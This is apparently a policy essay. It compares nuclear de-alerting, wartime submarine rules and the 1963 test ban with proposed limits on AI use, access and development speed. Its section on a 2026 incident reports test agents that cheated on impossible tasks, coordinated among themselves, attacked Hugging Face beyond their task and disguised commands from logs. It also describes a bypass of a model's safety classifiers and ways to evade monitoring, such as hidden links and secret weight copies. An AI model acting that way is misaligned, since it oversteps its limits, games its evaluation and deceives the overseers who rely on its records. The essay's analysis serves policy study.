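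The simplest way to take American missiles off high alert uses a safety switch that every silo already has. Maintenance crews protect themselves by turning a key in the switch, which stops a launch signal from reaching the missile's engine. To reverse this, someone has to go back into the silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) quotes Blair's estimate that, with two teams for every ten missiles, the first of the 450 missiles the country then had would be ready after two and a half hours and the whole force in under 12. In 1994, Strategic Command had estimated about four days for a force of 580. The time depends mainly on how many teams are available.

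Other steps take more work to undo. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* suggests heaping 20 meters of earth on each silo, so that bulldozers would need hours to clear it. Sensors in the earth would send an "undisturbed" signal every minute or so. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces* (2008), Blair ranked a series of measures by how long they would take to reverse.

| Step | Time to undo | How well a rival could check it |
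|---|---|---|
| Heap earth on the silos | Some hours | Well, if the sensors work |
| Turn the safety switch in each silo | Under 12 hours to about four days | Modestly, in Blair's view; hardly at all, according to Bailey and Barish |
| Send submarines on patrol without an electronic part that they need to launch | About 24 hours | Modestly |
| Drop quick launches from the war plans | Many hours to re-aim the missiles, and days to restore the old procedures | Poorly |
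| Store warheads in empty silos or launch tubes near their missiles | Days to weeks | Well |
| Move warheads to a few depots on land | Weeks to months | Best, but the count has to be exact |

Blair found that deeper steps are easier to verify, but that verifying them also matters more. An inspector can more easily check that a missile has no warhead than see which way a switch is turned 20 meters underground. Edenburn and Trost, in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, compare ways of watching silo doors to make sure nobody puts the warheads back. Ten secret missiles would gain a cheater almost nothing while the other side has hundreds ready, but once each country has gathered its warheads in a few depots, even a handful of hidden weapons could destroy them all. Blair therefore made this last step conditional on inspectors accounting for every warhead and on Britain, France and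 China taking part.

### What the presidents changed and what they kept

The largest experiment in lowering nuclear alert levels took only days. On September 27, 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, President George H. W. Bush ordered American long-range bombers to stand down. Some had been ready for decades to take off at a few minutes' notice. Crews unloaded their nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and for the missiles on ten submarines, all due for retirement under a treaty. A week later, President Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and promised to keep his bombers at low readiness. Bush had also withdrawn shorter-range weapons in September, and chose not to negotiate over them because he thought talks would only keep them in service longer.

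In 1995 NATO lengthened the time its fighter aircraft would need to prepare for a nuclear mission from minutes to weeks, and in 2002 it extended that to months. In 1998 Britain announced that its submarine on patrol would need days rather than minutes to fire. The 1994 pledge on missile aiming did much less to delay a launch, because commanders can restore a missile's target within seconds.

Neither country adopted the central part of the 1997 plan, which was to make the silo missiles it meant to keep slower to launch. The Pentagon formally rejected de-alerting in 1999, telling Congress that many of the options were impossible to verify and that the rest would be dangerous in a crisis. Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 nuclear review kept nearly all American silo missiles on alert.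 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that about 1,940 warheads worldwide were ready for use at short notice in 2012, all but 130 of them American or Russian. China, India, Pakistan and Israel apparently kept none ready.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, doubts that 1991 is much of a precedent. Ford, a former American special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, points out that governments find it easy to stand down weapons they no longer want, or that are surplus to others they keep on alert. This fairly describes the Minuteman II missiles, but it fits the bombers less well, because the air force kept flying them and could have reloaded them within days. The bomber stand-down is therefore a precedent for slowing part of a nuclear force, but not all of it.

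The practice of keeping U.S. bombers unloaded also survived a partial test in February 2022, when President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert three days after invading Ukraine. The United States left its alert level unchanged and did not reload its bombers. But its silo missiles and submarines were already on alert, so it had little reason to hurry. Critics of de-alerting worry about a different case, a crisis in which neither side has any weapons ready.

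### The race to re-alert

Suppose both countries have taken their warheads off their missiles, and a war in Europe or Asia begins to look likely. Each government fears that the other will finish putting its warheads back first, so each wants to start early. When one side's first trucks leave a depot, the other becomes convinced that an attack is coming. Whichever side finishes first has a short period when it can fire and its rival cannot. Bailey and Barish call this a "regeneration race" and argue that the incentive to strike first would be high.

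Ford compares it to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on early victories before the larger Russian army finished mobilizing. Once Russia began to mobilize, German generals believed each day of waiting made defeat more likely, so mobilization led almost automatically to war.

He also separates two kinds of time. Advocates of de-alerting want to lengthen the minutes between a warning and a leader's decision whether to fire. Critics think more about the days or weeks of a growing crisis before any leader feels forced to do something that looks like preparing for war. A government whose forces are already on alert can leave them as they are through most of a crisis, but one whose forces are not may feel that it has to act much sooner. Governments also raise alert levels to send a message, as the United States did during the 1973 Middle East war to discourage Soviet intervention.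 Starting from a lower level would make such a message more alarming.

The critics add that the time needed to undo a step would shrink, because each side would practice re-arming and look for faster ways to do it. Bailey and Barish thought a government could quickly clear a blocked silo lid with explosives. Each side would also be tempted to secretly keep a few missiles ready. Ford thinks the worst case would be both sides cheating while each believed the other was honest, because one might attack and then find that the other could fire back.

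Inspection might not help. Bailey and Barish expect that in a crisis governments would treat foreign inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access. Ford sees a problem even with perfect monitoring, since a rival would learn of re-arming immediately from a reliable sensor on a silo, and the race to re-arm would start sooner. Without the sensor, neither side would trust the other and both would have a reason to cheat.

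Karas tried to find measures that avoided these problems. He wanted them to be visible and affordable, leave enough weapons safe from attack, take both sides about the same time to reverse, and not disrupt treaty negotiations. No measure convincingly met all his tests. Equal reversal times are especially hard to achieve because Russia relies more on land-based missiles and the United States more on submarines. Ford cites a Russian view, reported in the EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), that this is "an almost insoluble task".

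But Karas did not dismiss the idea. He imagined two gunslingers playing poker who have left their pistols with the barman. They can still fetch the pistols and fight, but on the way they have time to ask whether the quarrel is worth dying for. Another Sandia study, the Cooperative Monitoring Center's *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles*, compared the technical merits of different de-alerting steps but left open whether anyone should take them.

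### Would the winner of the race dare to fire?

Kristensen and McKinzie reply that the race already exists. In a crisis the United States would load its bombers, send more submarines to sea and bring others to full alert, all within days. Russia has similar plans, and each country would see the other preparing. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that if such a race is destabilizing for de-alerted forces, it is just as destabilizing for today's forces, and that a race lasting three months would be much safer than one lasting three hours.

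They also ask what a country would gain by getting its missiles ready first. In their example, two countries, red and blue, each have ten silo missiles with ten warheads per missile, and no submarines or bombers. All the missiles are off alert when a crisis begins. Blue gets its missiles ready first and fires two warheads at each red silo, which gives each red missile a 95 percent chance of being destroyed. The chance that blue destroys all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single missile could hit ten of blue's cities.

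This calculation leaves out how quickly either side re-arms, since it starts when the race is over and the loser is assumed to have nothing ready to fire. The result also depends heavily on the size of the force and the chance that each missile is destroyed. If each red missile had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one survived would fall to about 10 percent. If red had 100 missiles instead of ten, at the original 95 percent, at least one would almost certainly survive. Small forces in fixed places are therefore the most dangerous to de-alert.

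A 40 percent chance of losing ten cities would deter any leader who expected peace to continue. It might not deter one who was sure the other side was about to attack, because waiting would seem worse. Ford makes a similar point about Japan in 1941. Its leaders knew attacking the United States was a terrible gamble, but they thought the alternative was certain defeat by economic strangulation.

The real forces of 2012 were much larger. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that if every American and Russian weapon had been off alert and one side had struck by surprise, 37 Russian warheads or 88 American ones would probably have survived, counting only those in silos. The 37 Russian warheads could have caused more than 115 million casualties if they had hit American cities.

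Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, replies that the United States would have no good reason to re-alert its silo missiles in a crisis, so there would be no race. Most American warheads are on submarines that no enemy can find, and these are enough to deter an attack. This is good advice for a president, but it doesn't show that a frightened president would follow it. The argument also works better for the United States than for Russia, which in 2012 had more than 85 percent of its alert warheads on land-based missiles and only about two submarines on patrol. American and Russian experts at the EastWest Institute's 2009 seminar concluded that forces able to survive an attack, together with dialogue, could ease the fear of a race.

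Blair accepts that the design matters. His intermediate plan would scatter warheads among hundreds of silos and submarine tubes, each close to its missile, so that no small attack could destroy them. The critics are most convincing when all the warheads sit in a few depots, and much less so when silo missiles take half a day to ready while submarines stay hidden at sea.

### The rule that a radio message ended

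Submarine warfare tested, in wartime, a limit that could be undone immediately. Under the 1936 protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship that had obeyed an order to stop until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety. Lifeboats on the open sea did not usually count as a place of safety. Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States had all accepted this rule before the Second World War.

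On September 3, 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had mistaken it for an armed warship. Hitler still hoped for peace with Britain and ordered his submarines to leave passenger ships alone. But Britain was arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio, and Germany dropped one restriction after another. In August 1940 it announced it would sink ships on sight in the waters around Britain.

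The United States abandoned the rule even faster. On December 7, 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, naval headquarters in Washington ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on these violations, partly because Britain and the United States had acted similarly.

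The danger to surfaced submarines gave navies a motive to break the rule, and they could do so immediately. American submarines needed no new weapons or refitting, only a radio message, and crews trained to follow the rule could ignore it on the same patrol.

Some limits have lasted even though governments could have dropped them overnight. Britain and Germany both had poison gas ready throughout the Second World War but did not use it against each other's armies, because each expected the other to retaliate in kind. The 1972 naval agreement also survived several crises. In these cases neither side expected to gain much by breaking the limit first. How quickly a limit can be dropped matters more when the first side to break it could gain an advantage that its rival could not reverse.

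### The reversal-time condition

In such cases a limit protects a country only if undoing it takes its rival longer than the country needs to notice and respond. If *R* is the time needed to undo the limit, *D* the time to detect that this has begun, and *A* the time to take effective action, then

*R* > *D* + *A*

Blair came close to this in Senate testimony that Karas quotes. He wanted enough openness about warheads for each country to notice in time if the other began to re-alert. The de-alerting debate shows why detection alone is not enough. If the only possible response is to undo one's own limit, and this takes both sides equally long, then *A* equals *R* and the condition can never hold. The side that starts first finishes first, and its lead equals the time the other needed to notice and decide.

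A country therefore needs either weapons that are safe without a response, such as those hidden at sea, or a response that is faster than the violation. A defender can respond faster if it needs fewer weapons than the attacker does. By Blair's figures for the safety switch, each team would need about nine hours to restore its five missiles, so an attacker that wanted all 450 would need that long. A defender that only wanted to be able to retaliate would have its first missiles after two and a half hours. It could take up to six and a half hours to notice and make a decision, and still have those missiles ready by the time the attacker finished. A sensor that reports every minute would be fast enough, but inspectors who visit a few times a year would not. Even then, the restored missiles would be in silos and the defender might again feel pressure to fire them early, so submarines are the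 better answer.

A crisis tends to make all three times worse. Each side may have practiced undoing the limit, which shortens *R*. Expelling the inspectors lengthens *D*, and arguments among allies about what to do lengthen *A*. *R* should also be based on the quickest method anyone can find, such as using explosives to clear a blocked silo lid, not on the official procedure.

Protecting against mistakes is a separate and much easier problem. A limit prevents a disaster like the one people feared in 1995 if undoing the limit takes longer than discovering the error. A missile crosses the world in about half an hour, so if nothing has landed by then, the alarm was false. A safety switch that takes hours to reverse leaves more than enough time to find this out, even if it would fail in a race. Blair and his critics disagreed largely because he was thinking mainly about errors and they were thinking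 mainly about deliberate attacks.

### Approval settings, cut cables and locked weights

Three limits on AI differ greatly in how long they would take to undo. The first is a setting that makes an AI system wait for a person's approval. The second is a network cable that the operator has physically removed, cutting a system off from the outside world. The third is split custody of the model's weights, in which the owner encrypts the file and divides the key between two or more parties, perhaps rival governments, so that no party can unlock the model alone. Split custody is the nearest equivalent to storing warheads away from their missiles.

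The times below are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the condition.

| Limit | Time to undo | Time to detect | Time to respond | Does it protect the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval setting, with a daily check of the logs | 5 minutes | Up to 24 hours | 2 hours | No |
| Approval setting, with a live signal to the rival | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 2 hours | No |
| Cut cable, with a monitored seal | 12 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | Yes, with 5 hours to spare |
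| Cut cable, but the operator has a hidden radio link | A few minutes | Perhaps never | 6 hours | No |
| Split custody, with no other copies | 60 days to train a replacement | 10 days | 20 days | Yes, with 30 days to spare |
| Split custody, but the owner kept a copy | 15 minutes | Perhaps never | 20 days | No |

Better monitoring cannot make the approval setting work as a limit. Even if the rival learned of the change within a minute, it would have only four minutes to respond. It could respond that fast only by automating its response, for example by having its own weapons drop their approval step as soon as the signal arrived. That would recreate launch on warning, and a faulty sensor could then set off both sides' weapons. The setting would not reliably prevent mistakes either. Russian officers in 1995 needed about eight minutes to see that the rocket was harmless, and by then a commander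 who believed a false alarm could have switched off the approval step.

An approval rule would still prevent accidents in ordinary times, when nobody wants to switch it off, but, like the submarine rule, it would probably not last long into a war.

A cut cable does better because reconnecting it takes physical work and a broken seal can give a clear signal. The assumed 12 hours covers bringing in a crew, laying a new line and installing equipment at both ends. The rival could use its 6 hours of response time to disconnect its own power grid or warn its banks. But an operator who has prepared a radio link needs only minutes, so inspectors would have to search for other connections before a crisis began. An hour is also an optimistic estimate for detecting anything less visible than a broken seal, as OpenAI's slowness to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face suggests.

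Split custody gives the most time, but Blair's warning about depots applies to it even more strongly. If two governments locked away their best models and one secretly kept a copy, it would have a working system when its rival had none. Loading a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. Inspectors can hope to count warheads, which are heavy and contain radioactive material, but a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives. The 60 days in the table therefore apply only if both sides know that no other copies exist. An agreement could not easily assure them of this for a model that many engineers had already handled, though it might for one trained from the start in a sealed building with inspectors present.

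Governments could also make the approval step slower to remove. If a technician had to open each drone and spend half an hour replacing a part before it could fire without permission, ten technicians would need 50 hours to convert 1,000 drones, and a rival might notice the work. The safety switch is useful for the same reason, since someone has to climb down into every silo. Lamberth and Scharre's objection to fixing the code in hardware applies here too, because an army would also find it harder to repair its own software. It would have to accept that difficulty every day in peacetime to get two days' warning in a crisis.

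## Does the danger begin before deployment?

Two days' warning helps only if the harm would come from the use that a limit restricts. This is mostly true of nuclear missiles, since a missile that stays in its silo hurts nobody. It is less true of AI, because developers run a new model many thousands of times before they release it, and thieves can copy it at any stage. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can ignore the developer's rules on how to use it.

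### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on an internal model that the company calls highly persistent, and meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so they came across one another.

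METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board by July 13. One agent sent the others hundreds of assignments. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

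METR's access was unusually good, but its findings have limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the team left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, though OpenAI has confirmed the attack. The team did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

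OpenAI's restrictions on these agents failed because the restrictions depended on software. Removing every cable would have worked better, but the agents would have lost tools they needed for the test. The incident is strong evidence against limits that begin at public release. It is weaker evidence against limits on use in general, because testing is a form of use and a limit could apply from the first time anyone runs the model.

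The danger can begin before deployment. In post-training, developers often let a model act in practice environments and reward it for succeeding, so it operates as an agent while they are still building it. The earlier incidents that METR set aside happened during training. A connectivity limit strict enough to protect outsiders would also have to cover the training run, so inspectors would need the same access to the data center as they would under a limit on building AI.

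The investigation also found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, always on a small scale. This is a problem for checking compliance from records. The hashed logs that researchers have proposed would show whether someone altered an entry later, but not whether the entry was false when the computer recorded it. Inspectors would need logs from equipment that the agents cannot reach.

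### Stolen weights and published weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download, which ended Meta's restriction to research use.

Developers now guard their best weights much more closely. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems that autumn. Many were probably minor and unrelated to weights, but the number gives some idea of how many openings a determined thief could look for.

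Withholding a model from the public makes it harder to distill, because distillation takes a great many of the model's answers, but it does not make the file any harder to steal. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a limit on building protects against both. They are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favors an international slowdown. If American companies slowed down, they argue, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse models and algorithms to steal.

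Once a developer publishes a model's weights, even the developer cannot control how others use it. Meta's license for Llama 2 forbade military use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, described a military chatbot they had built from a Llama model. Meta could say that they had broken its terms, but it could not take the model back. Within days of the news, Meta changed its rule to let American defense agencies use Llama.

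Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, so governments that want to limit how people use the most dangerous models would have to decide before release which weights no one may publish. Such a rule would resemble the nuclear nonproliferation treaty more than the naval agreement of 1972. It would be less restrictive than a ban on building, since a developer could still train the model and sell access to it. But every country with a capable developer would have to take part, because one published model would be enough to defeat the rule, and researchers and small companies that depend on free models would lose something valuable.

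Without that rule, restricting a closed model only delays access to its abilities. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing model weights, anyone who wants a withheld ability may need to wait only about that long for a free model that has it.

### One model, two sets of users

Access rules change what people can do with a model as long as its developer keeps the weights to itself. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, not the public, so that the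 software industry would have time to prepare.

Two months later the company began selling a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Flagged requests included some questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

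The safeguards have a measurable effect. In September Anthropic published side-by-side results for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The software blogger paddo (2026) noticed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, although the two have identical weights. The tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the gap also measures how much the safeguards reduce performance for honest users.

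Anthropic and the American government changed the access rules repeatedly during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| April 7 | Selected partners get access; the public does not | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Fable 5 opens to everyone, Mythos 5 to a small group | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Both models go offline for all customers | Anthropic, after a government order |
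| July 1 | Both return, with stricter cybersecurity safeguards on Fable | Anthropic, after the government lifted the order |
| August 6 | Fable's biology safeguards block about 85 percent fewer requests | Anthropic |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 opens to everyone, Mythos 5.2 to organizations that apply | Anthropic |
| By November 30 | Anthropic pauses general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic |

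The June episode shows how quickly a limit on access can take effect. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and that the company disabled both models for all customers. No treaty has taken a weapon out of service worldwide so fast, and nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that way. The government lifted the order after 19 days.

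The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, writes that the new classifier blocked the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through would not be detailed enough to help, and it can close accounts that keep trying. Still, an access rule of this kind reduces misuse but does not reliably prevent it.

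In August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard. Its tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a bioweapon "significant uplift", so the company at first blocked almost all questions about biology. Users complained that the model would not discuss symptoms or lab results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks to allow such questions while still blocking research in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. This was probably a sensible correction, but a treaty that fixed the classifier's rules would have slowed it down. If the treaty had instead left the rules to the company, the company could also have loosened them for worse reasons.

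Outsiders can check some limits on deployment without anyone's permission. Anyone with an account can test what Fable refuses. According to paddo, when users thought in July that Fable had become less capable, an outside testing firm showed within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model. Outsiders cannot easily check who has Mythos, what those customers do with it, or how Anthropic's own staff use it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's safety documentation, staff had an early version six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

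The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos also sit outside the weights. Someone who stole Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos, with no classifiers, application form or list of approved customers to restrict its use. The 2026 record therefore shows that a developer can enforce an access rule on its customers as long as it secures the weights and wants to keep the rule. Of these decisions, only the June order came from a government, and no rival government had any say in them.

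### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Some limits on how AI is used are meant to slow what gets built. In November 2026 the policy analyst Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that supporters of "pacing" AI could not say how it would work. Twelve days later Amodei proposed a specific rule in his outline for legislation. Under the rule, after a developer trains a significantly more capable frontier model, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait. He calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

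His outline reflects the view that the danger begins before release. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or commercial release.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei calls an experiment and not a permanent commitment. Staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The recommended wait was 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter one to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Anthropic had gone public only weeks before.

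A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let a company do research *s* times as fast as the old one, and the company has to wait *W* days before using it. The research it does in that time would have taken *W* / *s* days with the new model, so it loses

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 30 days and a 14-day wait costs 7. Over four successive models, each twice as useful as the last, the losses add up to 120 days and 28 days. If the new model makes research only 10 percent faster, a 60-day wait costs about five and a half days.

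More detailed estimates are similar. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, drew on the same group's work, so his figures are not an independent check. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. He assumes the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company could weaken a rule that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities by improving its models in many small steps.

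Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. At Gould and Bostock's rate of about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months after each model. The wait would probably need to be longer, because each added day of waiting produces less delay. Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait. He would also pause AI research while the US tried to negotiate a slowdown with China.

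He estimates that Anthropic's other measure, delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect. The delay looks more like a limit on building than the 14-day wait does, but Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so they have better methods when the run starts. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it throughout the period of rapid progress.

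Some academics think there is little to slow down. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful but no "great leap". METR's later estimate that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve almost twice as fast is evidence against him. But the waiting period suits this disagreement well. If new models speed up research only a little, *s* is close to 1 and the wait is almost no burden. It becomes a large burden only if the acceleration is real.

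### The test ban that moved testing underground

The closest precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963. It banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which it allowed as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. A test uses a weapon, often mainly to help design the next one, so many supporters hoped the treaty would slow the arms race as well as end the fallout.

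| Country | Air, space or water, before signing | Underground, before signing | Air, space or water, after signing | Underground, after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 114 | 0 | 701 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France (did not sign) | 4 | 4 | 46 | 156 |
| China (did not sign) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

All three signatories stopped testing above ground, but the two superpowers then tested more often than before. The United States went from an average of about 18 tests a year to about 24, a rate it kept up until 1992. The Soviet Union, which had previously tested underground only twice, went from about 16 a year to about 18. Published tallies differ by a few tests, but not by enough to change this pattern. France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980.

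Allowing underground tests was one of the concessions that made the 1963 test ban treaty possible. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only if underground testing continued vigorously, and President Kennedy promised the Senate that it would. Weapons laboratories then used underground tests to develop the small warheads that let one missile attack several cities. The missile agreements of 1972 did not limit these warheads either.

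The ban still achieved a good deal. Radioactive fallout declined steeply. The signatories gave up the largest explosions, such as the Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and could no longer study how a nuclear burst in space affects radar and satellites. Compliance was good, apart from some underground tests that leaked debris across borders, and could be verified without inspectors. But fallout had alarmed the public most, so the treaty probably weakened the pressure for a complete ban, which governments did not sign until 1996.

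### Where a speed limit is weaker than the test ban

In 1963 nuclear laboratories replaced tests in the air with tests underground. Under a waiting period, AI laboratories would use the previous model in place of the newest one. If anything, the older model is the better substitute, since it is already running, while underground tests required drilling. A waiting period can therefore slow the building of AI, but by months at most on present estimates.

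A limit on using AI models to improve their successors is much harder to check than the test ban was. Other countries could detect a forbidden nuclear test from a distance, but they can't see whether a model is improving its successor or doing safety research, which Anthropic's version of the limit allows. The two kinds of work overlap, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The chips would also draw much the same current in both cases. An evaluator inside the company could read the work and judge which kind it is, and Anthropic has let METR in. Rival governments have not agreed to any such inspections.

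Lifland and his colleagues prefer to cap the computing power that a company may use for AI research. A cap's advantage is that it is a number, but an inspector would still have to tell chips that run research agents from chips that run agents for paying customers.

A company can break a waiting period in minutes, as it can other limits on use. How much a violation matters depends on the length of the wait. In the example of four models that each double the speed of research, a company that secretly ignored a 14-day wait would gain about 28 days on its rivals, which would matter little to a government and would not justify intrusive inspections. A company that ignored a 60-day wait would gain about 120 days. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a gain of that size could decide who leads. Lengthening the wait enough to matter also gives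 companies more reason to cheat, so the checking has to improve too.

The 60-day wait would not have prevented the July attack either, because developers would use that time to test the new model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Thieves could copy the weights during the wait as easily as after it. But the wait would give developers time to discover whether a model behaves as those agents did before using it to help design the next one.

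The proposal improves on the 1963 treaty in one respect. Governments needed new negotiations to go beyond the test ban, while the agency in Amodei's plan could extend the wait from 60 days to 180 by its own decision if a test went badly. That makes a speed limit worth having within one country with evaluators on site. Between the United States and China, it would depend on trust, because neither government could tell whether a laboratory had waited 60 days or only said it had.
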